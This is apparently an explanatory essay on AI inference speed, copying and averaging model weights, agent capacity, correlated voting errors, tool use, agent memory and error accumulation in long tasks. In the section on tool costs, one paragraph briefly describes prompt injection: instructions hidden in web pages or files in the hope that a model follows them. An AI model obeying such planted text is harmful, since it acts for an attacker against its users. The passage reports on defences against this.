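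Most of that penalty applies only at the highest speeds. If the user accepts 1,913 tokens a second instead of 2,059, the system can serve enough other users to produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. The trade-off is less favorable for larger models and longer contexts. Each conversation has its own KV cache, which the chips must read for each new token, and sharing the weights among users doesn't reduce the amount of cache to be read.

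Providers let customers choose among points on this curve. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra at standard speed. Fast mode is up to twice as fast for twice the price, and customers who can wait pay half the standard price. Erdil found that the speeds offered in 2024 made sense only if customers valued a token in proportion to about the cube of its speed, so that they would pay eight times as much for tokens that came twice as fast. That seems like a lot to pay for an agent that works overnight, but perhaps not for a programmer who is waiting for the output.

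Cerebras says its own speed is fairly cheap. Its systems pass each token from wafer to wafer, so while one wafer works on one user's token, the others work on other users' tokens, and little of the hardware sits idle. James Wang, a marketing director at the company, told VentureBeat that its prices are in the middle to upper part of the range for ordinary AI chips. But memory on a wafer is scarce. Xie and colleagues calculate that running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a million-token context would take at least 20 of the company's systems, or about 40 to handle 256 requests at once, and put the upfront investment at over $20 million. They expect OpenAI to limit the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to 256,000 tokens of context, a quarter of the full window, to save memory. Wang also acknowledged that serving Kimi left the company without room to offer several other large models at the same time.

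The cost of speed is falling, but it is unclear how quickly. Erdil estimated that each new generation of Nvidia chips up to the H100 raised the speed available at a given price by about 25%. Cerebras plans to double its speed every year. Going from 750 tokens a second to the 59,000 that a 17-microsecond pass would allow would take 20 generations at Erdil's rate, or a little over six years at the rate Cerebras plans.

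## Can a model be copied as freely as a file?

A trained model's weights are an ordinary file. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, and the copy has every fact and skill that the original got from training. People can't copy their skills this way, so training a second accountant takes about as long as training the first. Of the four digital advantages, neural networks inherit copying most directly.

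A model can be copied quickly. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second can transfer them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton bases a broad argument on this difference between machines and brains. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing. In return, the same model can run on physically different chips, and Hinton calls it immortal because it survives the loss of any of them.

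A computer could instead learn to exploit the quirks of its own analogue circuits, much as a brain does with its own neurons. This would take very little power, but what it learned would work only on that one piece of hardware and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Such a computer can pass on what it has learned only by training a newer one to imitate its outputs, which is slow.

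Immortal models can also pool what they learn. Thousands of copies each read different data and work out how they would change their weights, and then all of them apply the average change. In CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way. At the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister measured in people, the same exchange would take about 3,200 years. This comparison may overstate the machines' advantage, because a tiny change to a trillion weights may contain very little knowledge.

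The averaging works because of how training adjusts weights. Suppose N copies start from the same weights w, and copy i calculates from its own data that the weights should move in the direction −gᵢ. Each copy then sets

new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where η sets the size of the step. If each copy has an equal share of the data, the result is what a single copy would get by processing all of it in one large batch. Companies already train large models across thousands of chips in this way.

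The pooling happens during training. The copies that answer users' questions normally keep their weights fixed, so they have no changes to average.

The method is also exact only if the copies combine their changes after every step. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the correct output is twice the input. One copy, training alone, learns the weights 1 and 2, and another learns 2 and 1. Both copies give the correct output, but averaging their weights gives 1.5 and 1.5, which multiply the input by 2.25. Averaging often still works for large networks that started from the same weights and haven't drifted far apart, but it isn't guaranteed to.

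Some objections to Hinton concern the word "immortal". *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that immortal computations have never existed, because software is only a configuration of hardware. That may be right as philosophy, but engineers can still reproduce the configuration on another machine, which is all Hinton's argument requires.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues, more practically, that artificial general intelligence may need hardware and software that cannot be separated, and that such machines would have advantages in a world worried about climate change. This argument is about which machines will turn out to be best, and it doesn't affect how easily digital ones can be copied. Hinton himself points out that backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating weight changes, scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

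Identical weights don't always give identical answers. Chips round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the processor adds first. These differences rarely matter, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the two texts diverge from there.

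### What it takes to run a copy

A stored copy does nothing until someone loads it onto chips with enough fast memory. Holding 1 TB of weights takes at least 13 of Nvidia's 80 GB H100s, and running conversations takes additional memory.

But a company can usually add a second AI worker without loading a second set of weights, because many conversations can share the same weights. Each conversation needs only its own KV cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the memory use for Kimi K2.6, whose trillion parameters take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. A conversation of about 8,500 tokens adds a cache of roughly 0.28 GB, so the weights take up as much memory as the caches of about 1,800 such conversations.

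The same arrangement works on a single chip. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a mathematics competition entry that ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on one H100. The weights filled about 75 GB, and the remaining 5 GB held the caches for eight simultaneous attempts at each problem.

Sharing the weights saves time as well as memory, since the chips read them once for everybody. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips needs

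868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

to write 1,000 tokens in each of B conversations. One conversation takes 0.87 seconds and 870 take 1.3 seconds, so the rack does 870 times the work in one and a half times the time. Beyond about 870, the arithmetic units have no spare capacity, and extra conversations only slow the others down. Longer prompts lower this limit considerably, to about 130 conversations when each prompt has 25,000 tokens.

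The formula leaves out delays between chips, so it overestimates speed. After comparing its calculations with 111 real test runs, Epoch AI reduced its estimate of the rack's total output from over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Agents are more demanding to serve than chat. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions with up to 200 turns and more than 100,000 tokens of context. It measures how many agents a system can serve while giving each at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, long conversations take up so much of the chips' own memory that operators have to move some caches to slower storage.

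### How many agents could the world run?

Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. At 35 tokens a second per conversation, the slowest speed Epoch AI considered acceptable, the chips could run about 570 million conversations at once with the shorter prompts and 14 million with the longer ones. An estimate of how many AIs the world can run therefore means little unless it specifies a context length.

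In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that manufacturers could build enough AI chips to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. They used projected shipments of memory chips from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many AI chips could be built, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

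Those roughly 33 million to 167 million agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, because an agent that never stops runs 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which needs less compute, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

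These figures are upper limits. Li and Bye note that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware, and companies also need chips for training and experiments. In a separate revenue calculation, they conservatively assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. Applying that share here would leave about 7 million to 33 million agents on the top models. That is still a very large workforce, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

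Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times.

### What copies do not share

Two agents that run on the same weights share what they learned in training, but not what either has learned since. If one of them discovers after three hours that a program fails because of an outdated library, the discovery is in its own context and perhaps its notes, so another agent with the same weights may spend three hours finding the same fault.

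An operator can avoid some of this by copying the cache too. The 0.28 GB for a conversation of 8,500 tokens would cross the same 10-gigabit link in about a quarter of a second. Both agents would then have the same documents and half-finished reasoning and could try different ideas from there, whereas a person cannot be duplicated partway through a task.

Joining two agents back together is much harder. Software can't simply merge their caches, because each entry depends on the text that came before it, and the two texts differ. Instead, each agent usually writes a summary for the others to read, as people do. If 1,000 agents each write 500 tokens, the summaries fill half of a million-token context window. Summaries from 10,000 agents would fill it five times over, so some agents would have to summarise the summaries, losing detail at each stage.

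To make the experience permanent, a company would have to train the model on it. A person or program would first need to decide which of the agents' conclusions were correct, and the training would risk catastrophic forgetting.

Hinton's averaging solves neither problem, and it also dilutes rare discoveries. If only one copy in 1,000 has seen something new, averaging shrinks the resulting weight change to a thousandth of its size. The networks in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed hundreds of exposures to learn a fact even without this dilution, so the model probably wouldn't learn a single agent's discovery in a usable form unless the company repeated it many times in the training data.

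The transfer itself is relatively easy. At 16 bits for each of a trillion weights, one copy's changes come to 2 TB, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits would take 100 seconds over the same link. Data centres have much faster connections, and engineers can compress the changes.

### When do more copies give a better answer?

The answers of several copies can be combined by majority vote, even if the copies never exchange anything. Suppose three copies answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the copies always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single copy.

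Copies of one model have the same gaps and the same misconceptions, and differ only through their prompts and the random choice of tokens. Statisticians describe the overlap with an effective number of voters:

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that, by this measure, a committee is never worth more than 1/ρ independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

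Measured correlations can be much higher than that. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined trading signals from language models and found a correlation of 0.96 among three calls, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the errors had been independent.

Adding voters can even lower accuracy. For example, a model might be right 97% of the time on nine-tenths of its yes-or-no questions but, because of a misconception, only 27% of the time on the rest, for an average of 90%. A majority vote of three copies would score about 91.6%. A vote of a thousand would get practically all of the first group right and practically all of the second group wrong, bringing the score back to 90%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that shared errors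 can leave some error that larger committees don't remove. Its mathematical model, calibrated on votes from 28 language models, also predicted losses on questions held back for testing.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using them instead of copies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. It is more worrying that the more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

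Other tests also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, used as judges, were worth only two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This comparison slightly understates what voting can do, because weak models' votes counted as much as the best model's. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so better weighting would probably not have recovered most of the loss.

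Choosing a diverse group of models reduces errors modestly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On the academic test MMLU-Pro, for example, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups.

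Voting works best on problems with many possible wrong answers. If three of eight copies find the right number and the other five each give a different wrong one, the right number wins with three votes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which voting among a model's own attempts raised its score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The gain shrinks as models improve.

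Repeated attempts help more when answers can be checked reliably than when they are chosen by vote. Nitarach's best run got 42 of the competition's 50 problems right by voting among eight attempts. The organisers found that the same model produced at least one correct answer to about 45.5 problems on average in 20 attempts, and to about 49 in 100 attempts. The model could often find a correct answer that the vote failed to select. With a perfect checker, one correct attempt is enough, so if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time and 1,000 almost always will.

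### Ten thousand agents on one proof

Mathematics has such a checker, because a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

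The run amounts to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent working without a break. A single agent might have needed less time, because agents working in parallel can repeat one another's work and follow many dead ends at once, some of which a single agent would have avoided after the first failure.

Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a promising direction, and the 88 hours don't include all of the search. Either way, the result shows how much copies can achieve when many of them can try different approaches and a program can check the results.

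The copies did not make any single line of reasoning longer. At 54 tokens a second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent can write about 17 million tokens in 88 hours. Ten thousand agents can write 170 billion in that time, but not as a single chain in which each token depends on the one before. A proof that needed such a chain of 100 million tokens would have taken three weeks at that speed with any number of agents.

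Most large tasks mix work that agents can share with work that must happen in order. If a fraction s must happen in order and N copies divide the rest perfectly, the task gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If 5% of a task must be done one step after another, 10,000 copies of a model finish it about 20 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies are barely faster than that. If the share is 1%, 10,000 copies are about 99 times as fast. Extra copies hardly speed up repeated squaring modulo a number whose prime factors are secret.

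Dividing a fixed amount of computing among more copies can make results worse, because each copy has less time to work on the problem. Nitarach also tried the smaller gpt-oss-20b under the competition's five-hour limit. With eight attempts per problem, it averaged 31 correct answers over three runs, which ranged from 28 to 35. With 32 shorter attempts per problem, it got 26 in a single run.

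## What do external tools restore, and what do they cost?

Copies of a model tend to make the same arithmetic mistakes, so adding more copies to a vote does little to correct them. Calling an ordinary program avoids those mistakes by moving the sum onto the processor, which calculates exactly. A search engine, a database or a file of notes can similarly restore exact storage. But the model still has to decide when to use a tool, write the right instructions and make use of the result, and it can get any of these wrong.

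### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how much a company earned from selling 8,473 licences at $1,296 each. Before the model starts, the software puts a description of each available tool into the context. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) defines a tool by its name, its description, the inputs it accepts and the function that runs when the model calls it.

The model first has to recognise that it needs the tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a calculator and asked them to square 1,000 numbers of 4 to 40 digits. The calculator could have corrected 656 of Mistral Small 3.1's answers, but the model didn't call it in 305 of those cases.

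Next, the model writes the call, which names the code tool and gives it a one-line program, print(8473 * 1296). If the model writes 1269 instead of 1296, the processor will multiply correctly but the answer will be wrong. Models also call tools that don't exist. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that most models completed fewer tasks when they made more errors in their tool calls.

Software outside the network then recognises the call, pauses the model and runs the program on an ordinary processor. The multiplication takes far less than a millisecond, but the service that runs it may be overloaded or switched off.

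The result, 10981008, enters the context as tokens, and the model has to copy it into its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro got some of its long additions wrong when copying the result. The model also has to use the number correctly. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for all 1,000 squares and got none of them right. On a set of word problems with large numbers, forcing it to use the calculator corrected 10 wrong answers but made 219 right answers wrong.

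To use an external tool, a model has to recognise the need for it, write the call, copy the result and use that result. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, the whole procedure works about 96% of the time, because the processor running the tool adds almost no errors but can't correct the model's.

Researchers had connected language models to calculators and web browsers by the end of 2021. *PAL* (2022) had a language model write a program as its reasoning for every problem and left the calculation to a Python interpreter, so a correct program guaranteed a correct answer. This approach beat much larger models that reasoned in words. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. The model inserted trial calls into ordinary text, and the training kept those whose results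 made the next words easier to predict.

Today's models can put much more work into a single call. *OpenGCUA* (2026) reports that OpenAI now recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate a computer mainly by writing short programs rather than by clicking. A model that lists ten clicks in advance has to choose them all before it sees the result of the first. A program can check the screen after each action and choose the next one accordingly, without another pass through the network.

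### The same model with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) presents a test that needs a lot of exact calculation and no outside knowledge. The model receives a list of known rules, each of which names three of twelve switches and holds when all three are on. It also receives 32 examples showing which switches are on, which known rules count, and whether the number of counted rules that hold is odd or even. One unknown rule also counts in every example. The model must find that rule's three switches from 220 possible sets.

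With 127 known rules, about half of which count in any example, the model has to check roughly 2,000 rules without a slip before it can even start looking for the unknown one. Code does this in under a second. Koplow and colleagues ran two leading models with reasoning set to high:

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
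| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code happened because the server was overloaded.

Another experiment separated writing a program from running it. After two small Qwen3 models had solved a case with 31 known rules, the researchers left the working program in the context, switched off code execution and gave the models the next case. Neither model could carry out the program well enough to do better than guessing, even with three chances to revise its answer.

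Koplow and colleagues designed the test to be hard without code, so the gain on most work is smaller. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 research-level mathematics questions. Sol solved 68 with web search but no code, and 90 with both. The second run also used a higher reasoning setting, so the gain can't all be attributed to code. Without code, Sol gave no answer to 16 questions, and it often used up its tokens on repeated searches.

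Tools also tend to help weaker models more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tools raised GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2% and Claude Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the two companies. Mythos 5 had fewer questions left to gain, but its net gain was also smaller as a share of the questions it had missed without tools, at 13% compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) found a similar pattern on another task, where code added 42 percentage points to the score of the small model GPT-4o-mini but only 2 to 5 points for two models that already calculated correctly.

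The newest models still benefit from external tools. In September 2026, access to code and the web improved the overall scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on *The Endless Exam* (2026), which asks for mathematical constructions.

### Looking facts up

For facts, the usual tool is a search engine. The model writes a query, and the software returns a few titles and extracts as text. Wu and colleagues compared six open models on 314 short factual questions, first without search and then with a search on every question:

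| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 30% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 31% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 69% |

When given search, the smallest model beat every larger model without it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same result for a different pair of models. A developer who wants broad recall can therefore add search instead of parameters. Knowledge in the weights still helps, because a model writes better queries when its weights already contain knowledge of the subject.

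Search makes less difference when the model already knows most of the answers. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to describe things that real users had mentioned in chats, it scored 85% without search and 86% with it. OpenAI measured how often the reasoning version of GPT-5 made false claims in long answers. On one of three tests, the rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% in OpenAI's chart of results with browsing. On the other two, browsing reduced the rate from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8%.

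Academic citations are harder to get right because every name and date has to be exact. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong, according to HumanProgress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*.

A database can be more exact than a search engine because it returns the stored record itself, and it has no reversal curse. But it can't easily connect facts that nobody has linked. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) argues that this is a reason to keep improving what models store in their weights, since simple retrieval falls short on complex or indirect questions.

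### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent can also write its own records. In an example from *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), an agent that operates a computer reads the total of overdue payments in a workbook and saves it as a note because it will need the figure for a later report. The software keeps notes separate from the session summary, so the exact total is preserved even if the summary leaves it out.

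*MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes one such memory for a coding agent. When the agent learns something reusable, such as the cause of an error, it writes a short note, and the software adds an identifier and the time. Before a later task, the agent writes a query. The software converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the notes with the most similar lists, and returns short previews. The agent then picks which notes to read in full. The file stores notes without loss, but the agent can fail to write a note, fail to search for it, or choose the wrong preview.

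Failures in the surrounding software can be hard to spot. In *Organon* (2026), a system of agents that searches for better algorithms, worker agents labelled their attempts by topic so that the system could favour new ideas. They wrote the labels in a form that the software didn't recognise, so the system selected using empty data until the agent in charge noticed that its log contained no topics.

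A note can also be out of date even when it is easy to find. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks in which a tool had changed since the agent last used it. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time. The paper reports that the old experience lowered success by 54 percentage points, which implies that agents without it succeeded almost every time. When the researchers replaced the agent's history with one that ended by reading back the stored result, agents copied that habit and success rose to 88%. People who evaluate agent memory often write the histories themselves, so they may be missing most of this problem.

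Assistants that keep notes about their users can also read too much into a single remark. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote memories after a chat in which the user made one passing remark suggesting anxiety about numbers or forms. Between 78% and 100% of the notes recorded the anxiety as a lasting trait. Later answers left out somewhat more of the information the user needed, although for some models an earlier chat without the remark had nearly the same effect.

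Keeping the original text avoids such errors. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) found that agents that searched raw chat logs, trying one query after another, did about as well as systems that first condense conversations into structured memories. An agent with the raw logs has to search more, but it can still look up the exact wording.

### Proof checkers

A calculator gives a model exact arithmetic, and a proof checker does something comparable for mathematical reasoning. In Lean, a widely used checker, people or models write the theorem and its proof as code. A small program then tests whether every step follows logically from what came before.

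A model can use Lean to check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k, so given a = 2m and b = 2n, the proof has to supply a k for which a + b = 2k. If the model offers m + n, Lean accepts the proof. If it offers m + n + 1, Lean rejects the proof and returns an error message, and the model can try again.

Checking each step of a proof keeps errors from accumulating. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, it will get the whole proof right about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker tests each step and the model retries any that fail, the model will finish after about 1,010 attempts at single steps. This estimate assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, and that the model has chosen a route that leads to the theorem. A calculator does an entire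 sum, but a checker gives the model little help in choosing that route.

A proof can be exact even if an unreliable model wrote it, as with the computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof. But the checker guarantees only the statement in the code. For example, Mohsenvand's guarantee for Sketchpad rests on a Lean proof that assumes the surrounding program lays the numbers out properly and the pencil-and-paper methods compute what they should. Mohsenvand acknowledges that Lean has not checked either assumption. Both seem safe for long addition, but it is harder to be sure when the theorem concerns complicated software and few people can read the formal statement.

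### What tools cost

The most obvious drawback of external tools is delay. A local calculator adds almost none, but *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) puts the time to retrieve documents at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. At 750 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol could write 1,500 tokens during a two-second search. The faster the model, the more text it could write during the same search.

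Tools also depend on services and permissions that the model doesn't control. With 255 known rules, Sol lost four of its 50 answers to server overload. Safety checks can also interrupt the work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic screens everything Claude Opus 5 reads, including memory, files and search results. If the screening flags a cybersecurity risk, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over, so one search result can change which model does the rest of the job.

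Models can misjudge when to call a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared models' calls with what each model could do unaided. On arithmetic, models called a tool they didn't need or skipped one they did need in 26.5% to 54% of decisions. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil-language model that, at one stage of training, called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages, mostly without need, including a Wikipedia search for "hi".

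The network often contains the information it needs to decide well whether to use a tool, but reading that information seems to be much easier than getting the model to act on it. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on models' internal values, and for most models it predicted the need for a tool better than the models did when asked. In the Tamil model, a single direction in its internal values almost perfectly separated messages that needed a tool from those that didn't. But when the developers used that direction to discourage calls, the 176 fell only to 126.

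Search can also bring in irrelevant, false or hostile material. Wu and colleagues tested how well gpt-oss-120b could describe things that users had mentioned. Without search, it answered 150 of 500 questions well. Forcing it to search made 32% of those answers worse, including its correct description of "Sky Blue" as a colour, but improved 44% of its answers to the other 350 questions.

*DeepStress* (2026) replaced all the relevant search results with false ones. Models still correctly answered many of the questions they could often answer from memory, but their accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required search. Knowledge in the weights therefore protects against bad sources, but models usually search when they lack that knowledge.

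Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file, hoping the model will follow them. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark of these attacks, but that it resists attacks on agents in general about as well as two earlier models did.

### Whose ability is it?

People disagree about whether a model with a calculator can do arithmetic. Some, like Hofstadter, compare it to a person with a calculator. We wouldn't say that a student who had learned to press the keys had learned long multiplication. Mohsenvand likewise writes that tool use is exact but moves the computation outside the network.

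The argument affects how people interpret test scores. In a 2025 discussion thread titled *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, a user objected that a model's developers had reported its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, with web search on. The user argued that nearly all models score about the same with search, and that search doesn't help a model write a factually consistent story. The developers agreed that the test was meant to measure knowledge stored in the model, but said it was also a fair test of how well a model uses the web.

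The other side judges AI by what the whole system can do. OpenAI took this approach when it compared ChatGPT agent, which can always browse, with a version of an older model that could also browse. A philosophical argument from 1998 also supports this view. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything down in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts its contents.

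Speed makes the comparison with Otto stronger. A fast typist, at ten characters a second, needs four seconds just to enter two 20-digit numbers into a calculator. A model that packs three digits into each token can write the whole call to multiply them in about 30 tokens, which takes about half a second at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed and 0.04 seconds at its highest. It could make thousands of such calls in an hour, so a person with a calculator is a poor guide to how much exact arithmetic such a system can do.

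But Otto reaches for his notebook whenever he needs it, and models don't reliably do this with their tools. The two small Qwen3 models failed once they could no longer run code, which suggests that writing the right program is the model's own ability, while exact execution belongs to the whole system, including the processor. Neither side's slogan captures this division. Writing the program is also demanding, since Llama 3.2 3B had access to a processor but scored zero because it lacked the skill to use it.

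For a company choosing an accounting assistant, the system's score is the relevant one, provided that the tests include the decision to call the tool. The model's own score matters more when tools are unavailable or the model fails to call them. Tool use can hide differences between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 5 without tools, but only 1.4 points higher with them, according to Anthropic figures reported by Vellum.

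## Is the gap closing through scaling or through scaffolding?

When an AI system scores higher than last year's, its model may be larger or better trained, it may write more reasoning before it answers, or the software around it, called scaffolding, may have improved. The difference matters because a better model keeps its ability wherever it runs, while longer reasoning uses more tokens on every problem, and scaffolding helps only with tasks someone has built it for.

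### What would separate the causes

To measure the effect of a better model, a tester has to change the weights and keep the prompt, token limit and software the same. For reasoning, the tester keeps the same weights and varies only how much the model may write. For scaffolding, the tester compares a model that has tools, notes or repeated attempts with the same model without them. Ideally, both should use the same total number of tokens, because a system that makes eight attempts also gets eight times as much reasoning.

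Even these comparisons can mislead, since switching reasoning off may handicap a model that was trained to use it. Most before-and-after scores are harder still to interpret because several things change at once. Mohsenvand's October test of long addition used newer models than Google's February test, and the models also had far more room to write. Companies often report each new model at its best reasoning setting and with their own software. Some comparisons are cleaner, such as Koplow and colleagues' test of the same models on the same problems with and without code.

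### How errors build up

A computer can repeat a simple step millions of times without a mistake, so long procedures are a good test of how much of that reliability a model or system has. As with the carries in a long sum, a model that gets each step right with probability p, and never corrects an error, completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length that it completes half the time is therefore

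n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9% accuracy, the length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. To complete a million steps half the time, the model could make only about one error in 1.4 million steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can look slower than it is. A rise in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

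They then tested how well models carry out a supplied plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of several common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models were from the Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion) families and answered without reasoning.

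All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. Since all the models used the same prompt and software, this is fairly clean evidence that size itself helps.

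The models also became less accurate over the course of the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the history contained more errors, and greater model size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

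Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Deleting old turns from the context also reduced the effect of earlier errors in models that didn't reason, and deleting them requires only a software change.

The longest runs came from models that reasoned about a whole list of words in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up even four numbers in one reply, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made roughly one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models. The test is easier than it sounds because a network can add up parts of a list in parallel.

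The formula is also only a rough guide. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, using 200,000 prompts, and found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the results poorly. They assume instead that small errors in attention accumulate over the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

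accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))
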